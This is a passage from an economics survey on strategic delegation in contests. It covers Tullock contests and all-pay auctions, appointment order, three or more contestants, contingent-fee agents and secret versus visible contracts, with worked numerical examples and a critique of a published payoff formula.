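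If there is no most extreme delegate, unequal rivals have no equilibrium in which each makes a definite choice, because whatever acting valuation the favourite picks, a higher one would have been better. Brandauer and Englmaier also find no equilibrium in which the sides choose at random. But in his earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Preference Characteristics and Overconfidence on Economic Incentives* (2004), Englmaier explains that the standard proofs of existence don't apply to this model, and he offers only an intuition against such an equilibrium.

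They set the problem aside because no real country has an infinitely radical citizen. The favourite's choice therefore depends entirely on the limit. With true valuations of 1 and 4, the favourite earns 3.325 with a limit of 10 and could never earn more than 3.5, so a higher limit would add little.

### When one side appoints first

Suppose the first country, with true valuation V, appoints its minister before the second country, with true valuation W, appoints its own. The second country follows the rule above and picks a minister who brings total effort to W/2, which it can do whenever the first country's acting valuation, a, is somewhat above W/2. The second country's chance of winning is then W/(2a), by the same formula as before, and the first country's is 1 − W/(2a).

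The first country also pays that share of the total effort. Its own-terms payoff is therefore

(V − W/2) · (1 − W/(2a))

which, multiplied out, is

V − W/2 − W · (2V − W)/(4a)

For the first country, a chance p of winning is worth pV and costs pW/2. Appointing a more extreme minister raises p, which benefits the country if V is more than W/2 and harms it if V is less.

Brandauer and Englmaier reach a different conclusion. They hold that the country that appoints first should always send its most extreme citizen, whether it cares more about the prize than its rival or less. In the notation used here, they give the first country's payoff as

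V/2 − W · (W + 2V)/(4a)

which does rise with a for any valuations. But this formula can't be right. Suppose both countries value the prize at 1 and the first sends a minister who also values it at 1. The second country's best reply is to do the same, so the contest is exactly what it would have been without ministers, and each side should earn 0.25. The printed formula gives −0.25.

It also conflicts with the payoffs that Brandauer and Englmaier derive later in the same paper for simultaneous appointments, whether the countries are equal or unequal. Those payoffs agree with the formula derived here. The same expression appears in Englmaier's dissertation, so the mistake isn't a late misprint.

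An underdog that isn't far behind can gain a great deal by appointing its minister first. Suppose V = 3 and W = 4. If neither country delegates, the first earns 0.55 and the second earns 1.31. If the first country appoints a minister who values the prize at 10, the second responds with one who values it at 2.5. The first then wins 80% of the time and earns 0.8, while the second earns 0.4. The first country's payoff approaches 1 as its minister's valuation rises further. If it had instead appointed a minister who shared its own valuation of 3, the second would have appointed one with a valuation of 6, and the first would have earned 0.33.

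An underdog that is far behind should not appoint an extreme minister. If V = 1 and W = 4, a minister who values the prize at 10 again wins 80% of the time, because the second country's reply doesn't depend on what the prize is truly worth to the first. But the minister spends 1.6, leaving the country with −0.8. As the minister becomes more extreme, the payoff approaches −1. The country does better to appoint someone who values the prize at about half what the country does, and let the second country take the aggressive role. If the second country's most extreme citizen values the prize at 10, this earns the first country 0.025, the same as when both appoint at the same time.

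The threshold of W/2 is exact only when there is no limit on how extreme ministers can be. With W = 4 and a limit of 10 on both sides, going first with an extreme minister beats going first with a mild one only if V is above about 2.15.

In an appendix, Brandauer and Englmaier compare the two countries' payoffs and conclude that the first to appoint always comes out well ahead, provided that its most extreme citizen values the prize highly enough. But they calculate the first country's payoff using its minister's valuation instead of its true one, which makes almost any increase in aggression look like a success. In the example with V = 1 and W = 4, a minister who values the prize at 10 has an 80% chance of winning it and exerts an effort of 1.6, for a payoff of 6.4. The country itself values the prize at only 1, so it loses 0.8.

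Brandauer and Englmaier (2009, *Review of Economic Design*) state in their abstract that groups may delegate to more or less radical members, depending on the order of moves and on how aggressive the two medians are relative to each other. The corrected formula supports that general statement. Going first makes an underdog radical if it values the prize at more than half of what its rival does, and leaves it moderate otherwise.

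### Who wants to go first?

Baik and Shogren found that when contestants commit to efforts directly, the underdog wants to go first and the favourite is happy to wait. Baik, Lee and Lee (2022) explain in *Endogenous Timing in Three-Player Tullock Contests* that the weaker player can go first to show that it will exert little effort, which avoids a contest where both exert a lot. The stronger player can then see how much effort it needs and avoid wasting any.

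Brandauer and Englmaier say that their model contradicts this result, because in it both countries want to appoint first. With the corrected payoff, they both want this only if their valuations differ by less than a factor of about two. In the example with valuations of 3 and 4, the first to appoint gets to be the aggressive one, and both countries want that role. But with valuations of 1 and 4, the favourite sends its most extreme citizen and the underdog sends a mild one, whether they appoint in turn or at the same time.

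The two models differ because a country that appoints second can still make a commitment of its own. Suppose the underdog values the prize at 1 and the favourite values it at 4. If the underdog commits to a low effort, the favourite can only choose its own effort in reply, and a low effort is enough. The underdog then earns 0.0625. If the underdog instead appoints a mild minister, the favourite can reply with an extreme one, who will fight harder than the favourite itself would. The underdog then earns 0.025 if ministers' valuations are limited to 10, so it would rather commit to an effort. But with valuations of 3 and 4, an underdog that goes first earns only about 0.56 by committing to an effort, compared with 0.8 by appointing a minister who values the prize at 10.

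Delegates may also be able to choose when to act. Baik and colleagues describe a model by Baik and Lee (2013) in which two players hire delegates, who then decide when to exert effort. The delegate with less to gain from winning goes first, as the underdog does in Baik and Shogren's model.

The two kinds of commitment differ most when the rivals are equal. Neither rival gains by committing to an effort first, as the previous section showed. But if both value the prize at 1 and one appoints someone who values it at 10 before the other chooses an appointee, the first earns 0.475 instead of 0.25. In *Contractual Incentive Provision and Commitment in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Gürtler finds the same contrast between two equally placed firms whose employees lobby for a government contract. A firm gains by fixing its employee's pay before its competitor does, but not by committing to lobbying expenses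 first.

### Do arms races fit the model?

Brandauer and Englmaier suggest that their model can explain some features of arms races, and they offer a Cold War example that they admit is anecdotal. The hawkish Ronald Reagan became president of the United States in 1981, and the dovish Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union in 1985. This is what one would expect if one country appointed an aggressive leader and the other responded with a mild one.

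The history fits the model loosely at best. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko both took office after Reagan and before Gorbachev, so the Soviet Union passed up two earlier chances to respond with a dove. Party leaders chose Gorbachev, so the model's median voter played no part. The model also requires that they chose him because a milder leader was the best response to Reagan, and the order of events alone can't show that.

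Brandauer and Englmaier also cite work by the political scientist Ido Oren, who found that high military spending on one side went with low spending on the other, both for India and Pakistan and for the United States and the Soviet Union. This is somewhat better evidence because it concerns a pattern in spending instead of one pair of leaders. But an underdog in an ordinary Tullock contest also spends less when the favourite spends more, even without delegation. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to compare the leaders' valuations with those of the people who chose them, and check whether the side that cared more picked someone more extreme than itself while the other side picked someone milder.

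## What changes when the highest effort always wins, or when there are three or more contestants?

In a two-sided Tullock contest, an underdog does best to back down, because driving the rival out would take about as much effort as the prize is worth to the rival. In an all-pay auction, doing so takes about half as much effort, which makes it worthwhile for some underdogs.

### Acting valuations in the all-pay auction

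Suppose the rival's acting valuation is fixed at b and everyone can see it. A contestant with true valuation V picks an acting valuation, a, before the bidding starts. The bidding then has only one equilibrium (Kirkegaard 2010, *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*), so each choice of a leads to a definite expected result.

If a is above b, the contestant's bids are spread evenly from 0 to b and average b/2. The rival bids only a fraction b/a of the time, and wins half the time when it does. The contestant's chance of winning is therefore 1 − b/(2a), and its own-terms payoff is

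V · (1 − b/(2a)) − b/2

Raising *a* further makes the rival stay out more often without changing what the contestant spends, so the contestant's payoff keeps rising towards V − b/2.

If a is below b, the roles are reversed. The contestant bids a fraction a/b of the time, averages a/2 when it does, and wins half of those contests. Its own-terms payoff is

(a/(2b)) · (V − a)

This is highest at a = V/2, where it equals V²/(8b). An underdog should therefore either act on half its true valuation or leap over its rival and act on the highest valuation it can. With no limit on a, leaping is better if V − b/2 is more than V²/(8b), which rearranges to

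4b² − 8Vb + V² < 0

The larger root is b = (1 + √3/2) · V, or about 1.87 times V. An underdog should leap if the rival's acting valuation is below that, and back down if it is above. (The inequality also fails when b is less than about 0.13 times V, but V/2 is then above b, so the contestant can't be the weaker bidder by acting on V/2. It should still go as high as it can.)

Here are the results for V = 1 against a rival fixed at 1.5 and a rival fixed at 4:

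| Acting valuation | Chance of winning, b = 1.5 | Own-terms payoff, b = 1.5 | Chance of winning, b = 4 | Own-terms payoff, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 0.083 | 6.3% | 0.031 |
| 1 (honest) | 33.3% | 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Matching the rival | 50% | −0.25 | 50% | −1.5 |
| 4.5 | 83.3% | 0.083 | 55.6% | −1.44 |
| 10 | 92.5% | 0.175 | 80% | −1.2 |
| Rising without limit | towards 100% | towards 0.25 | towards 100% | towards −1 |

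Against the rival whose valuation is 1.5, moderate exaggeration is the worst choice. The underdog loses on average if it acts on any valuation between 1 and 3, and it has to go above 4.5 to do better than it would by backing down. Against the rival whose valuation is 4, no amount of exaggeration helps.

Leaping takes less effort here than in a Tullock contest. The delegate's bids average only b/2, but they are spread so evenly that the rival can't profit from any bid. In a Tullock contest, the delegate's effort is predictable, and the rival can still profit from a small effort until the delegate's effort reaches b.

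Favourites and equals also gain more from exaggerating in the all-pay auction than in a Tullock contest. With V = 4 and b = 3, a favourite in a Tullock contest gained almost nothing by exaggerating. In the all-pay auction, it earns 1 by being honest, and the more it exaggerates, the closer its payoff gets to 2.5. If both sides value the prize at 1, an honest contestant earns 0, but it can earn 0.125 by acting as if the prize were worth 0.5, or 0.45 by acting as if it were worth 10.

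If two contestants with the same true valuation choose at the same time which valuation to act on, and neither can go above 10, one chooses 10 and the other 0.5. They earn 0.725 and 0.0125, so even the one that chooses 0.5 does better than if both were honest. Konrad, Peters and Wärneryd (2004) find the same pattern in *Delegation in first-price all-pay auctions*, where identical buyers pay agents to bid for them. The buyers offer different contracts, and both gain.

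In the all-pay auction, the underdog can be the aggressive side. With true valuations of 3 and 4 and a limit of 10 on the valuations they act on, the favourite acts on 10 and the underdog on 1.5 in one equilibrium. In another, the underdog acts on 10 and the favourite on 2, and the underdog earns 1.7 while the favourite earns 0.2. The underdog never takes the aggressive role in a Tullock contest with simultaneous choices. With true valuations of 1 and 4, it can't do so in the all-pay auction either, because acting on a higher valuation than the favourite's takes too much effort even when the favourite acts on only 2.

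All of these figures assume that each side knows the other's acting valuation exactly. Kirkegaard analyses contests in which each contestant draws its valuation privately from a range, and everyone knows the ranges. If the two ranges are the same and one is then extended slightly upwards, both contestants spend more on average, however small the uncertainty. If valuations were known, a slight increase in one of two equal valuations would leave that side's average spending unchanged and reduce the other's. A contestant that exaggerates its valuation a little may therefore lead an equal rival to spend more, not less.

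Greatly exaggerating one's valuation still works. As the stronger side's range of possible valuations grows without limit, the weaker side's average spending falls toward zero and the stronger side's approaches b/2, as before, where b is now the highest valuation the weaker side could have.

### Contests between the two extremes

Few real contests are pure raffles or pure auctions. The general Tullock contest covers the range between them as r, the power applied to effort, rises from 1.

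Suppose both sides settle on definite efforts. The contestant's chance of winning is then

p = aʳ/(aʳ + bʳ)

and its effort is r · a · p(1 − p), so its own-terms payoff is

V · p − r · a · p(1 − p)

A small increase in a from V changes this payoff in proportion to 2p − 1, which is positive for a favourite and negative for an underdog. For small changes, the two-sided result therefore holds for every exponent at which the sides choose definite efforts rather than randomising.

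When contestants value the prize equally, a larger exponent can make it profitable to act on a false valuation. At a = V = b, the payoff has zero slope, and its second derivative has the sign of r² − 2. Honesty is therefore a local maximum when r is below √2, about 1.41, and a local minimum when r is above it. Possajennikov reports the same boundary from work by Baye and Shin (1999) on contestants who commit directly to an effort. With r = 1.5 and V = b = 1, an honest contestant earns 0.125. It earns slightly more by acting on 0.8, and about 0.138 by acting on 1.59, where its rival only just breaks even. These gains are small, but a contestant can already benefit from acting on either a lower or a higher valuation than its own, as in the all-pay auction.

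When every exponent is above 2, nobody can settle on a definite effort. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves this. A contestant with exponent r covers its costs only if it wins at least (r − 1)/r of the time, which is more than half when r is above 2. Two contestants can't both win more than half the time, so at most one can stay in. A lone contestant would cut its effort almost to nothing, and then the others would come back in.

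The contestants have to randomize instead, and the results can be identical to those of the all-pay auction. *Rent seeking and rent dissipation* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2010) constructs such an equilibrium for a class of contests with some luck. According to Kirkegaard, it exists in the Tullock contest for any exponent of 2 or more, and average spending is the same as in the all-pay auction. There may be other equilibria, but *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart) gives conditions under which all of them match the auction in payoffs and total spending. If payoffs and spending match, the chances of winning and the own-terms payoffs must match too. The threshold of 1.87 can therefore apply in contests where the side with less effort sometimes wins. At an exponent of 2, for example, a side that exerts half as much effort as its rival wins one time in five.

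Under the Tullock rule, whatever the exponent, extra effort by the side that is ahead makes the other side's effort less effective. Sorokin and Matros (2026) call this suppression in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, and build a different rule that can reverse it. In a patent race with strong legal protection, research by the leading firm closes off options for the firm behind. If protection is weak, the firm behind can copy the leader's results or hire its staff, so the leader's research makes its rival's research more productive. Sorokin and Matros call this empowerment.

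Under empowerment, an underdog tries harder when the favourite does, but a favourite eases off when the underdog tries harder. Dixit's argument about small commitments then implies the opposite advice, that the favourite should act as if the prize were worth slightly less to it and the underdog as if it were worth slightly more. Anyone applying the two-sided result to a real contest therefore first needs to know whether a leader's effort hinders or helps the side behind.

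### Three or more contestants

Now return to the simple Tullock contest, but with n contestants. The equilibrium that Thach and colleagues set out has a convenient form. If everyone takes part and their acting valuations are a₁ to aₙ, total effort is

X = (n − 1)/(1/a₁ + … + 1/aₙ)

and a contestant with acting valuation a wins with chance s = 1 − X/a. A contestant stays out if its acting valuation is no higher than the total effort the others would exert without it.

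Each contestant's chance of winning, s, is its share of total effort, X, so its effort is s · X. Its own-terms payoff is (V − X) · s, because it expects to gain s · V from the prize and exerts s · X in effort.

Let S be the sum of 1/a over the contestant's rivals. Combining the two formulas gives s = S · X − (n − 2), so the payoff is

(V − X) · (S · X − n + 2)

The contestant can't choose X directly, but a higher acting valuation always raises it. The payoff is highest at

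X = V/2 + (n − 2)/(2S)

With two contestants, the last term is zero, so each wants total effort to equal half its true valuation, as before. With three or more, each wants total effort to exceed that half.

Suppose all n contestants have the same true valuation and choose their acting valuations at the same time. If they all choose a, then S = (n − 1)/a and X = (n − 1) · a/n. Substituting both into the condition above gives

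a = V · n(n − 1)/((n − 1)² + 1)

For V = 1, the results are:

| Contestants | Acting valuation | Total effort, honest | Total effort, inflated | Payoff each, honest | Payoff each, inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.111 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

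Two equal contestants don't inflate their valuations. Three inflate theirs by 20%, which reduces their payoffs by 40%. Ten inflate theirs by only about 10%, but this reduces their payoffs by almost 90%.

Three contestants face the same trap as the owners who paid their managers to sell too much. If one inflates its valuation while the other two stay honest, it does best by acting on a valuation of 1.5. It then wins half the time and earns 0.125, up from the 0.111 it would earn if all three were honest, while the other two earn 0.0625 each. If all three act on 1.2, each earns only 0.067, but a contestant that went back to honesty alone would earn even less, 0.0625.

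A contestant gains from inflating its valuation because its rivals respond by reducing their effort. In a Tullock contest among equals, a contestant reduces its effort when the others increase theirs if total effort is above half the prize's value. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) uses this to explain why seeing the first mover's effort changes nothing when there are two equal players, who together exert exactly half the prize's value. Three contestants with uninflated valuations exert two-thirds of it, so each would already reduce its effort if the others increased theirs.

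### Weak contestants in a crowd

If rivals' acting valuations are fixed, only the favourite in a two-sided contest gains by slightly inflating its own valuation, but every active contestant gains when there are three or more. Differentiating the payoff formula at the honest choice shows that a small increase helps if V · S is more than 1. An honest contestant takes part only if V · S is more than n − 2, which is at least 1 with three or more contestants, so everyone who takes part honestly meets this condition.

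The simple Tullock contest doesn't require Dixit's condition that no rival is an odds-on favourite, meaning one that wins more than half the time. Even when there is such a favourite, the other rivals reduce their effort enough for the contestant to benefit from raising its valuation.

An underdog can gain very little from raising its valuation. Suppose its true valuation is V = 1 and it faces two rivals whose valuations are fixed at 1.5. If it acts on its true valuation, it wins about 14% of the time and earns 0.0204. Its best acting valuation is 1.05, which raises its chance of winning to about 17% and its payoff to 0.0208.

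If both rivals act on 4 instead, they exert a total effort of 2 without the underdog. Raising its chance of winning by one percentage point would then take the underdog about 0.02 of effort but be worth only 0.01 to it, so it should stay out. It could enter by acting on more than 2, but that would raise the effort needed per percentage point even further, and its payoff would fall towards −3 as its acting valuation rose without limit. Against a single rival at 4, an underdog acting on its true valuation still earned 0.04.

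The underdog's small gain against the two rivals at 1.5 also depends on those rivals not responding. Suppose their true valuations are 1.5 and all three contestants can choose which valuation to act on. In one equilibrium, each of the stronger two acts on 2 and the underdog acts on 1. Total effort is then exactly 1, so the underdog gains nothing by taking part. Neither of the stronger two will act on less than 2, because that would let the underdog back in. They earn 0.25 each, compared with about 0.276 if all three acted on their true valuations, because the extra effort of keeping the underdog out outweighs the benefit of its absence.

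Overconfidence can also make contestants fight harder, depending on how many rivals they face. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) studies players who overestimate how much their effort counts. Suppose everyone values the prize at 1 and each player thinks its own effort counts double. By the paper's formulas, two such players each spend 0.222 instead of 0.25, because each thinks it is already likely to win and sees little reason to do more. Four such players each spend 0.24 instead of 0.1875, because each still expects to lose and thinks extra effort will help a lot. Five such players spend 1.11 in total, which is more than the prize is worth. Contestants who deliberately choose their acting valuations never spend more in total than the prize is worth, since none of them would spend more than its true chance of winning justifies.

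Overrating one's skill therefore differs from acting on a higher valuation, which always makes a contestant fight harder. Underestimating the cost of effort is equivalent to acting on a higher valuation, because behaviour depends only on the ratio of valuation to cost. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris describe a study by Ludwig and colleagues (2011) in which a player who underestimated its costs spent more and its unbiased rival spent less. The contest's organiser gained from the extra effort, but the biased player doesn't necessarily benefit when its rival spends less. If two players value the prize at 1 and one thinks effort costs half as much as it does, that player's true payoff is 0.222, compared with 0.25 if it had judged the cost correctly.

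### One principal with several agents

A principal could also send more than one agent into the contest. Suppose the principal and its rival both value the prize at 1. If the principal sends two agents who each value the prize at 1 and want to win all of it for themselves, together they win two-thirds of the time and spend 0.444. A single agent with an acting valuation of 2 would do the same, and the principal gets 0.222 instead of 0.25. If the principal instead values the prize at 2, it gains by sending two agents who share its valuation, because they drive the rival out and the principal's payoff rises from 0.89 to 1. If it values the prize at 4, two such agents also drive the rival out, but they keep spending to beat each other, so the principal earns 2 instead of the 2.56 it would earn with one agent.

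In the model by Díaz-García and colleagues, a coordinator tells each subordinate what the prize is worth. Each subordinate's reward is its share of the prize times the value it was told. The coordinator can't exaggerate to all of them, because the rewards must add up to exactly what it won.

The best reports rise with the square root of cost, so if one subordinate's effort costs four times as much as another's, the coordinator should report twice as high a value to the first. This rule holds for any number of subordinates, so the coordinator always has only two unknowns to solve for.

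The rule favours subordinates with higher costs because the opponent's share rises with the sum of the subordinates' ratios of cost to reported value. When two subordinates have been told the same value, a small increase in that value reduces the ratio more for the one with the higher cost. If their costs are equal, treating them differently gains nothing, and it is best to report the true value to both.

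The distortion can also drive the opponent out. Let V be the coordinator's valuation, W the opponent's, c₁ the opponent's unit cost, and c₂ and c₃ the subordinates' unit costs. With honest reports, the opponent quits if V · c₁/W is at least c₂ + c₃. With the best reports, it quits if

V · c₁/W ≥ 2√(c₂ · c₃)

The right-hand side is less than c₂ + c₃ unless the two costs are equal. If both valuations are 1 and the subordinates' costs are 10 and 3, honest reports drive the opponent out once its cost reaches 13, while the best reports do so at about 10.95.

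Driving the opponent out can leave the coordinator's side with less after costs. If the opponent's cost is 11, the coordinator's side wins about 92% of the prize with honest reports, and its subordinates spend about 0.33. With reports that follow the square-root rule, it wins the whole prize, but the subordinates spend 0.50. The side therefore keeps 0.50 after costs instead of 0.59, though the coordinator in the model ignores those costs.

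The result for equal costs depends on the restriction on rewards. A coordinator that cared only about its share of the prize would always report a higher value to both subordinates if it could. The model therefore shows how to divide a fixed amount of motivation among agents, but not whether the coordinator would gain by motivating all of them more.

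## What changes when the agent must be paid, or the rival cannot see the contract?

So far, delegates have worked for free, and the contestants who sent them have paid for their effort. Many lawyers instead bear the cost of the case, take a share of the award if they win, and get nothing if they lose. Schoonbeek (1999), in *A delegated agent in a winner-take-all contest*, notes that individuals who sue in the United States often hire lawyers on these terms.

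Call the agent's fee for winning a. The fee is all that the agent gains from winning, so it is also the agent's acting valuation. The contestant keeps V − a if the agent wins and owes nothing if the agent loses. In the simple Tullock contest, against a rival acting on b, the contestant's payoff is

(V − a) · a/(a + b)

A contestant who promised its agent the whole prize as a fee for winning would keep nothing, so it always promises less. If the two value money equally, the agent then fights less hard than the contestant would. A country could appoint a minister who cared more about the prize than its voters did, but a fee for winning can only give the agent a lower valuation than the contestant's.

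### Two equal rivals with agents

A higher fee makes the contestant win more often but leaves it with less when it does. If both sides can see the fees, the best fee is

a = √(b² + V · b) − b

*Contests with Bilateral Delegation* (Baik and Kim, 2014) shows that if both contestants value the prize at V, each promises its agent a third of it. Each agent is fighting for V/3 and so spends V/12, whereas the contestants would have spent V/4 each fighting for themselves. Each side still wins half the time. A winning contestant keeps 2V/3, so each contestant's expected payoff is V/3, up from V/4.

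The agents gain too, each earning V/12 on average after costs. *Equilibrium Contingent Compensation in Contests with Delegation* (Baik 2007) shows that the best contract pays nothing for losing and that agents may still earn more than they could elsewhere. Baik attributes these extra earnings to contestants having to reward winning instead of effort, because nobody can prove in court how hard an agent worked. Competition between agents doesn't remove them. An agent working for a smaller fee would fight less hard, so the contestant would turn down an offer to work for less.

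Both contestants gain when both hire agents, but neither would choose to hire one. Schoonbeek analyzes the case where only one side has an agent. That side promises its agent about 41% of the prize, the agent spends 0.086V, and the rival spends 0.207V. The first row of the table below shows what a contestant earns by fighting for itself when V = 1, and the second row shows what it earns by hiring.

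| | Rival fights for itself | Rival hires an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contestant fights for itself | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Contestant hires an agent | 0.172 | 0.333 |

A contestant earns more without an agent, whatever the rival does. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here hiring an agent is the cooperative choice. Both contestants would gain from a rule that made delegation compulsory, whereas the owners who paid their managers to sell too much would have gained from a ban on it.

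*In Defense of Lawyers* (Wärneryd 2000) makes this case for legal representation. It finds that even in contests where neither side could gain by committing to an effort, both prefer a rule that makes everyone act through agents whose effort is unobservable. However, the fee formula implies that a favourite that values the prize more than about 1.8 times as much as its rival does better if neither side has an agent.

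The gain also depends on which contracts the law allows. Santore and Viard (2001), in *Legal Fee Restrictions, Moral Hazard, and Attorney Rents*, point out that under simple assumptions it would be efficient for a lawyer to buy the client's claim outright, which the American Bar Association's model rules forbid. A lawyer who owned the claim would compete for its full value. If both of our equal contestants sold their claims, their lawyers would spend V/4 each and could afford to pay at most V/4 for a claim, which is what each contestant would expect to gain without delegating. So a ban that looks inefficient for one client and one lawyer can help the clients on both sides.

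### Hiring for skill and hiring for commitment

Kyung Hwan Baik distinguishes two motives for hiring an agent. The agent may be more skilled at the contest than the contestant, or the contestant may want to influence the rival by committing to a different way of fighting. Baik and In-Gyu Kim brought both motives into the study of contests in 1997, using a model in which the fees are fixed in advance. They concluded that skill is an important motive, and Brandauer and Englmaier report that no contestant in their model hires an agent less able than the contestant.

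Baik and In-Gyu Kim also found that total effort falls if both sides hire agents or only the favourite does, but rises if only the underdog does. For example, suppose the contestants value the prize at 1 and 4, and an agent who charges a quarter of the prize is eight times as effective per unit of effort as they are. If the underdog hires this agent, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 33%. The contest becomes closer, and total effort rises from 0.8 to 0.94. If the favourite hires the agent instead, its chance rises from 80% to 89%. The contest becomes more lopsided, and total effort falls to 0.2.

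An underdog that can set the fee itself may hire an agent purely as a commitment. With a true valuation of 1 and a rival at 4, it does best to promise an equally skilled agent 47% of the prize. It then wins only 11% of the time, but its payoff rises from 0.04 to 0.056 because the rival sees a weaker opponent and reduces its effort. Even with an agent 10% less effective than itself, the underdog's payoff would be 0.051. By the same formula, hiring an equally skilled agent raises the payoff of any underdog whose rival values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much. It never benefits a favourite, who would gain from a more aggressive agent but can't get one by offering a share of the prize.

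The exception is a contestant who values money differently from its agent. Schoonbeek considers a risk-averse contestant, for whom each extra unit of money adds less satisfaction than the last. In the extreme case, winning any sum, large or small, is worth about 1 unit of effort to the contestant. Suppose the prize is worth 4 in money and the rival values it at 4. If the contestant competes for itself, it is the familiar underdog, with a payoff of 0.04.

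This underdog can promise an agent almost all the money, since the little it keeps satisfies it almost as well as the whole sum would. The agent then fights for a prize worth nearly 4, the contest is even, and the underdog's payoff approaches 0.5. The rival's payoff falls from 2.56 to 1. An underdog that matched this rival through an unpaid delegate lost 0.5 on average because it bore the effort of 1 itself, whereas here the agent bears that effort in return for the money.

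Such a contestant comes close to having a bounded goal. The result also holds in less extreme cases. If satisfaction grows with the tenth root of money, the underdog should promise the agent about 84% of the prize, and its payoff rises from 0.06 to 0.44. But the underdog must be able to pay the agent out of the prize, which is possible if the prize is money but not if it is something like custody of a child.

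Schoonbeek's *Delegation with multiple instruments in a rent-seeking contest* (2007) returns to the question of who hires an agent, in a setting where agents can do things that the contestants can't. Neither side, one side or both sides may hire, and a bigger prize can make hiring either more or less attractive.

### Why equal bidders may hire unequal agents

Two bidders who value a prize equally expect to gain nothing from an all-pay auction, so they have more reason to delegate than equal rivals in a Tullock contest do. In the model by Konrad and colleagues, each buyer may bid in person or hire an agent, and Baik reports that both choose to hire. The contracts give the agents different bidding incentives from the buyers' own.

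The earlier analysis of acting valuations suggests why identical buyers end up with different contracts. A buyer does better with a mild agent, who rarely bids, if its rival's agent is very eager, and with an eager agent if its rival's is mild. Either buyer can be the one with the eager agent, so there is more than one equilibrium.

This reasoning applies when the buyer bears the cost of the bids, for instance through a fixed payment that covers the agent's expected losses. If agents pay for their own bids and receive only a fee for winning, the asymmetry disappears. With a prize worth 1 to both buyers, each offers its agent half of it for winning and expects to keep 0.25. If hiring were optional on those terms, only one buyer would hire an agent. That buyer would earn 0.125 and the other 0.5, so each would prefer that its rival do the hiring.

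Identical owners can also choose opposite contracts in tournaments between managers. *Delegation and Strategic Compensation in Tournaments* (Kräkel, 2000) finds one equilibrium in which both owners tell their managers to maximise profit, and others in which one owner rewards sales while the other penalises them.

### When the contract is secret

When the rival can't see the contract, changing it doesn't affect the rival's effort. Take a favourite with V = 4 and an underdog with V = 1. A delegate who visibly values the prize at 9 raises the favourite's payoff from 2.56 to 2.79, because the underdog spends less. If the favourite sends the same delegate in secret, the underdog still spends 0.16, the delegate spends 1.04, and the favourite's payoff falls to 2.43.

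An underdog can't gain from a secret change either. It could raise its payoff from 0.04 to 0.0625 by openly sending a delegate who valued the prize at 4/7. If the change were secret, the favourite would still spend 0.64. That is more than the prize is worth to the delegate, so the delegate would stay out and the underdog would get nothing.

Katz (1991) gives the general argument in *Game-Playing Agents*. If the rival can't see the contract, the contestant must take the rival's effort as given and can only try to make its agent choose the best reply. An agent that shares the contestant's true objective will already choose that reply, so a contract that gives it a different objective can only do harm. In equilibrium, the contest goes just as it would have without agents.

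Katz's conclusion holds only if everyone knows that some contract, such as selling the agent the claim, could make the agent act exactly as the principal would, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz considers these conditions unusual. When they fail, terms that a principal includes only to motivate the agent or share risk can also commit the agent in its dealings with rivals.

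When an agent works for a share of the prize, a rival who has never seen the contract still knows that nobody would promise the agent the whole prize, and can work out roughly how hard the agent will fight. Baik and Kim find that two equal contestants each promise their agent a third of the prize and earn V/3 whether or not the contracts are secret, because equally matched agents hardly react to small changes in each other's fees. Schoonbeek's risk-averse underdog also doesn't need its rival to see the contract. It gains mainly by paying someone else to fight, and it would promise the agent nearly everything even in secret.

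### Why the weaker side usually prefers secrecy

When the contestants value the prize differently, visibility affects the fees. Let p be a contestant's chance of winning in equilibrium. Baik and Kim's conditions imply that it promises its agent this share of the prize:

- visible contracts: (1 − p)/(2 − p)
- secret contracts: (1 − p)/(1 + p)

When contracts are visible, each side sets its fee partly to make the other's agent ease off, which leads a favourite to offer more and an underdog to offer less. Secrecy removes this motive, so the favourite's fee falls, the underdog's rises, and the two move closer together. A contestant whose probability of winning, p, is one half offers the same fee in both cases.

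Here are the results for true valuations of 1 and 4:

| | No agents | Visible fees | Secret fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog's acting valuation | 1 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Favourite's acting valuation | 4 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Underdog's chance of winning | 20% | 30% | 36% |
| Total effort | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Underdog's payoff | 0.04 | 0.180 | 0.186 |
| Favourite's payoff | 2.56 | 2.13 | 2.02 |

The underdog promises its agent a larger share of the prize than the favourite does, but a smaller sum. The underdog does much better under either a public or a secret contract than by fighting in person, because a fee for winning weakens the favourite's side much more than the underdog's. It does slightly better when the contracts are secret, because although it pays a higher fee than it would choose to announce, it faces a less aggressive rival agent.

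Baik and Kim find that this reverses once the favourite values the prize more than about 9.5 times as much as the underdog does. When the ratio is above 5, the underdog secretly promises its agent more than half the prize, though it would never announce a fee that high. At a ratio of 20, the underdog keeps about 0.075 with secret contracts and 0.081 with visible ones, because the higher fee costs it more than it gains from facing a milder opponent.

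A law that made both sides publish their contracts would therefore usually help the stronger side and hurt the weaker one. It would also reduce total effort, which matters if that effort is socially wasteful. Baik and Kim don't work out whether the two sides would publish voluntarily.

Publishing a contract may not be enough to influence a rival if the parties can secretly change it afterwards. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study public contracts that the parties can secretly renegotiate. They find that announcements can still influence rivals, depending on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and on how the rival's actions affect each principal. According to Baik, Wärneryd's case for compulsory lawyers holds even if the parties can secretly renegotiate. This is consistent with the results for equal contestants, which are the same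 whether contracts are secret or visible.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe a model by Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai (1997) in which delegation can regain its strategic value as long as rivals have some chance of observing the agent's contract accurately.

### When the rival sees the commitment imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error in the rival's observation of a commitment can remove the whole advantage of moving first.

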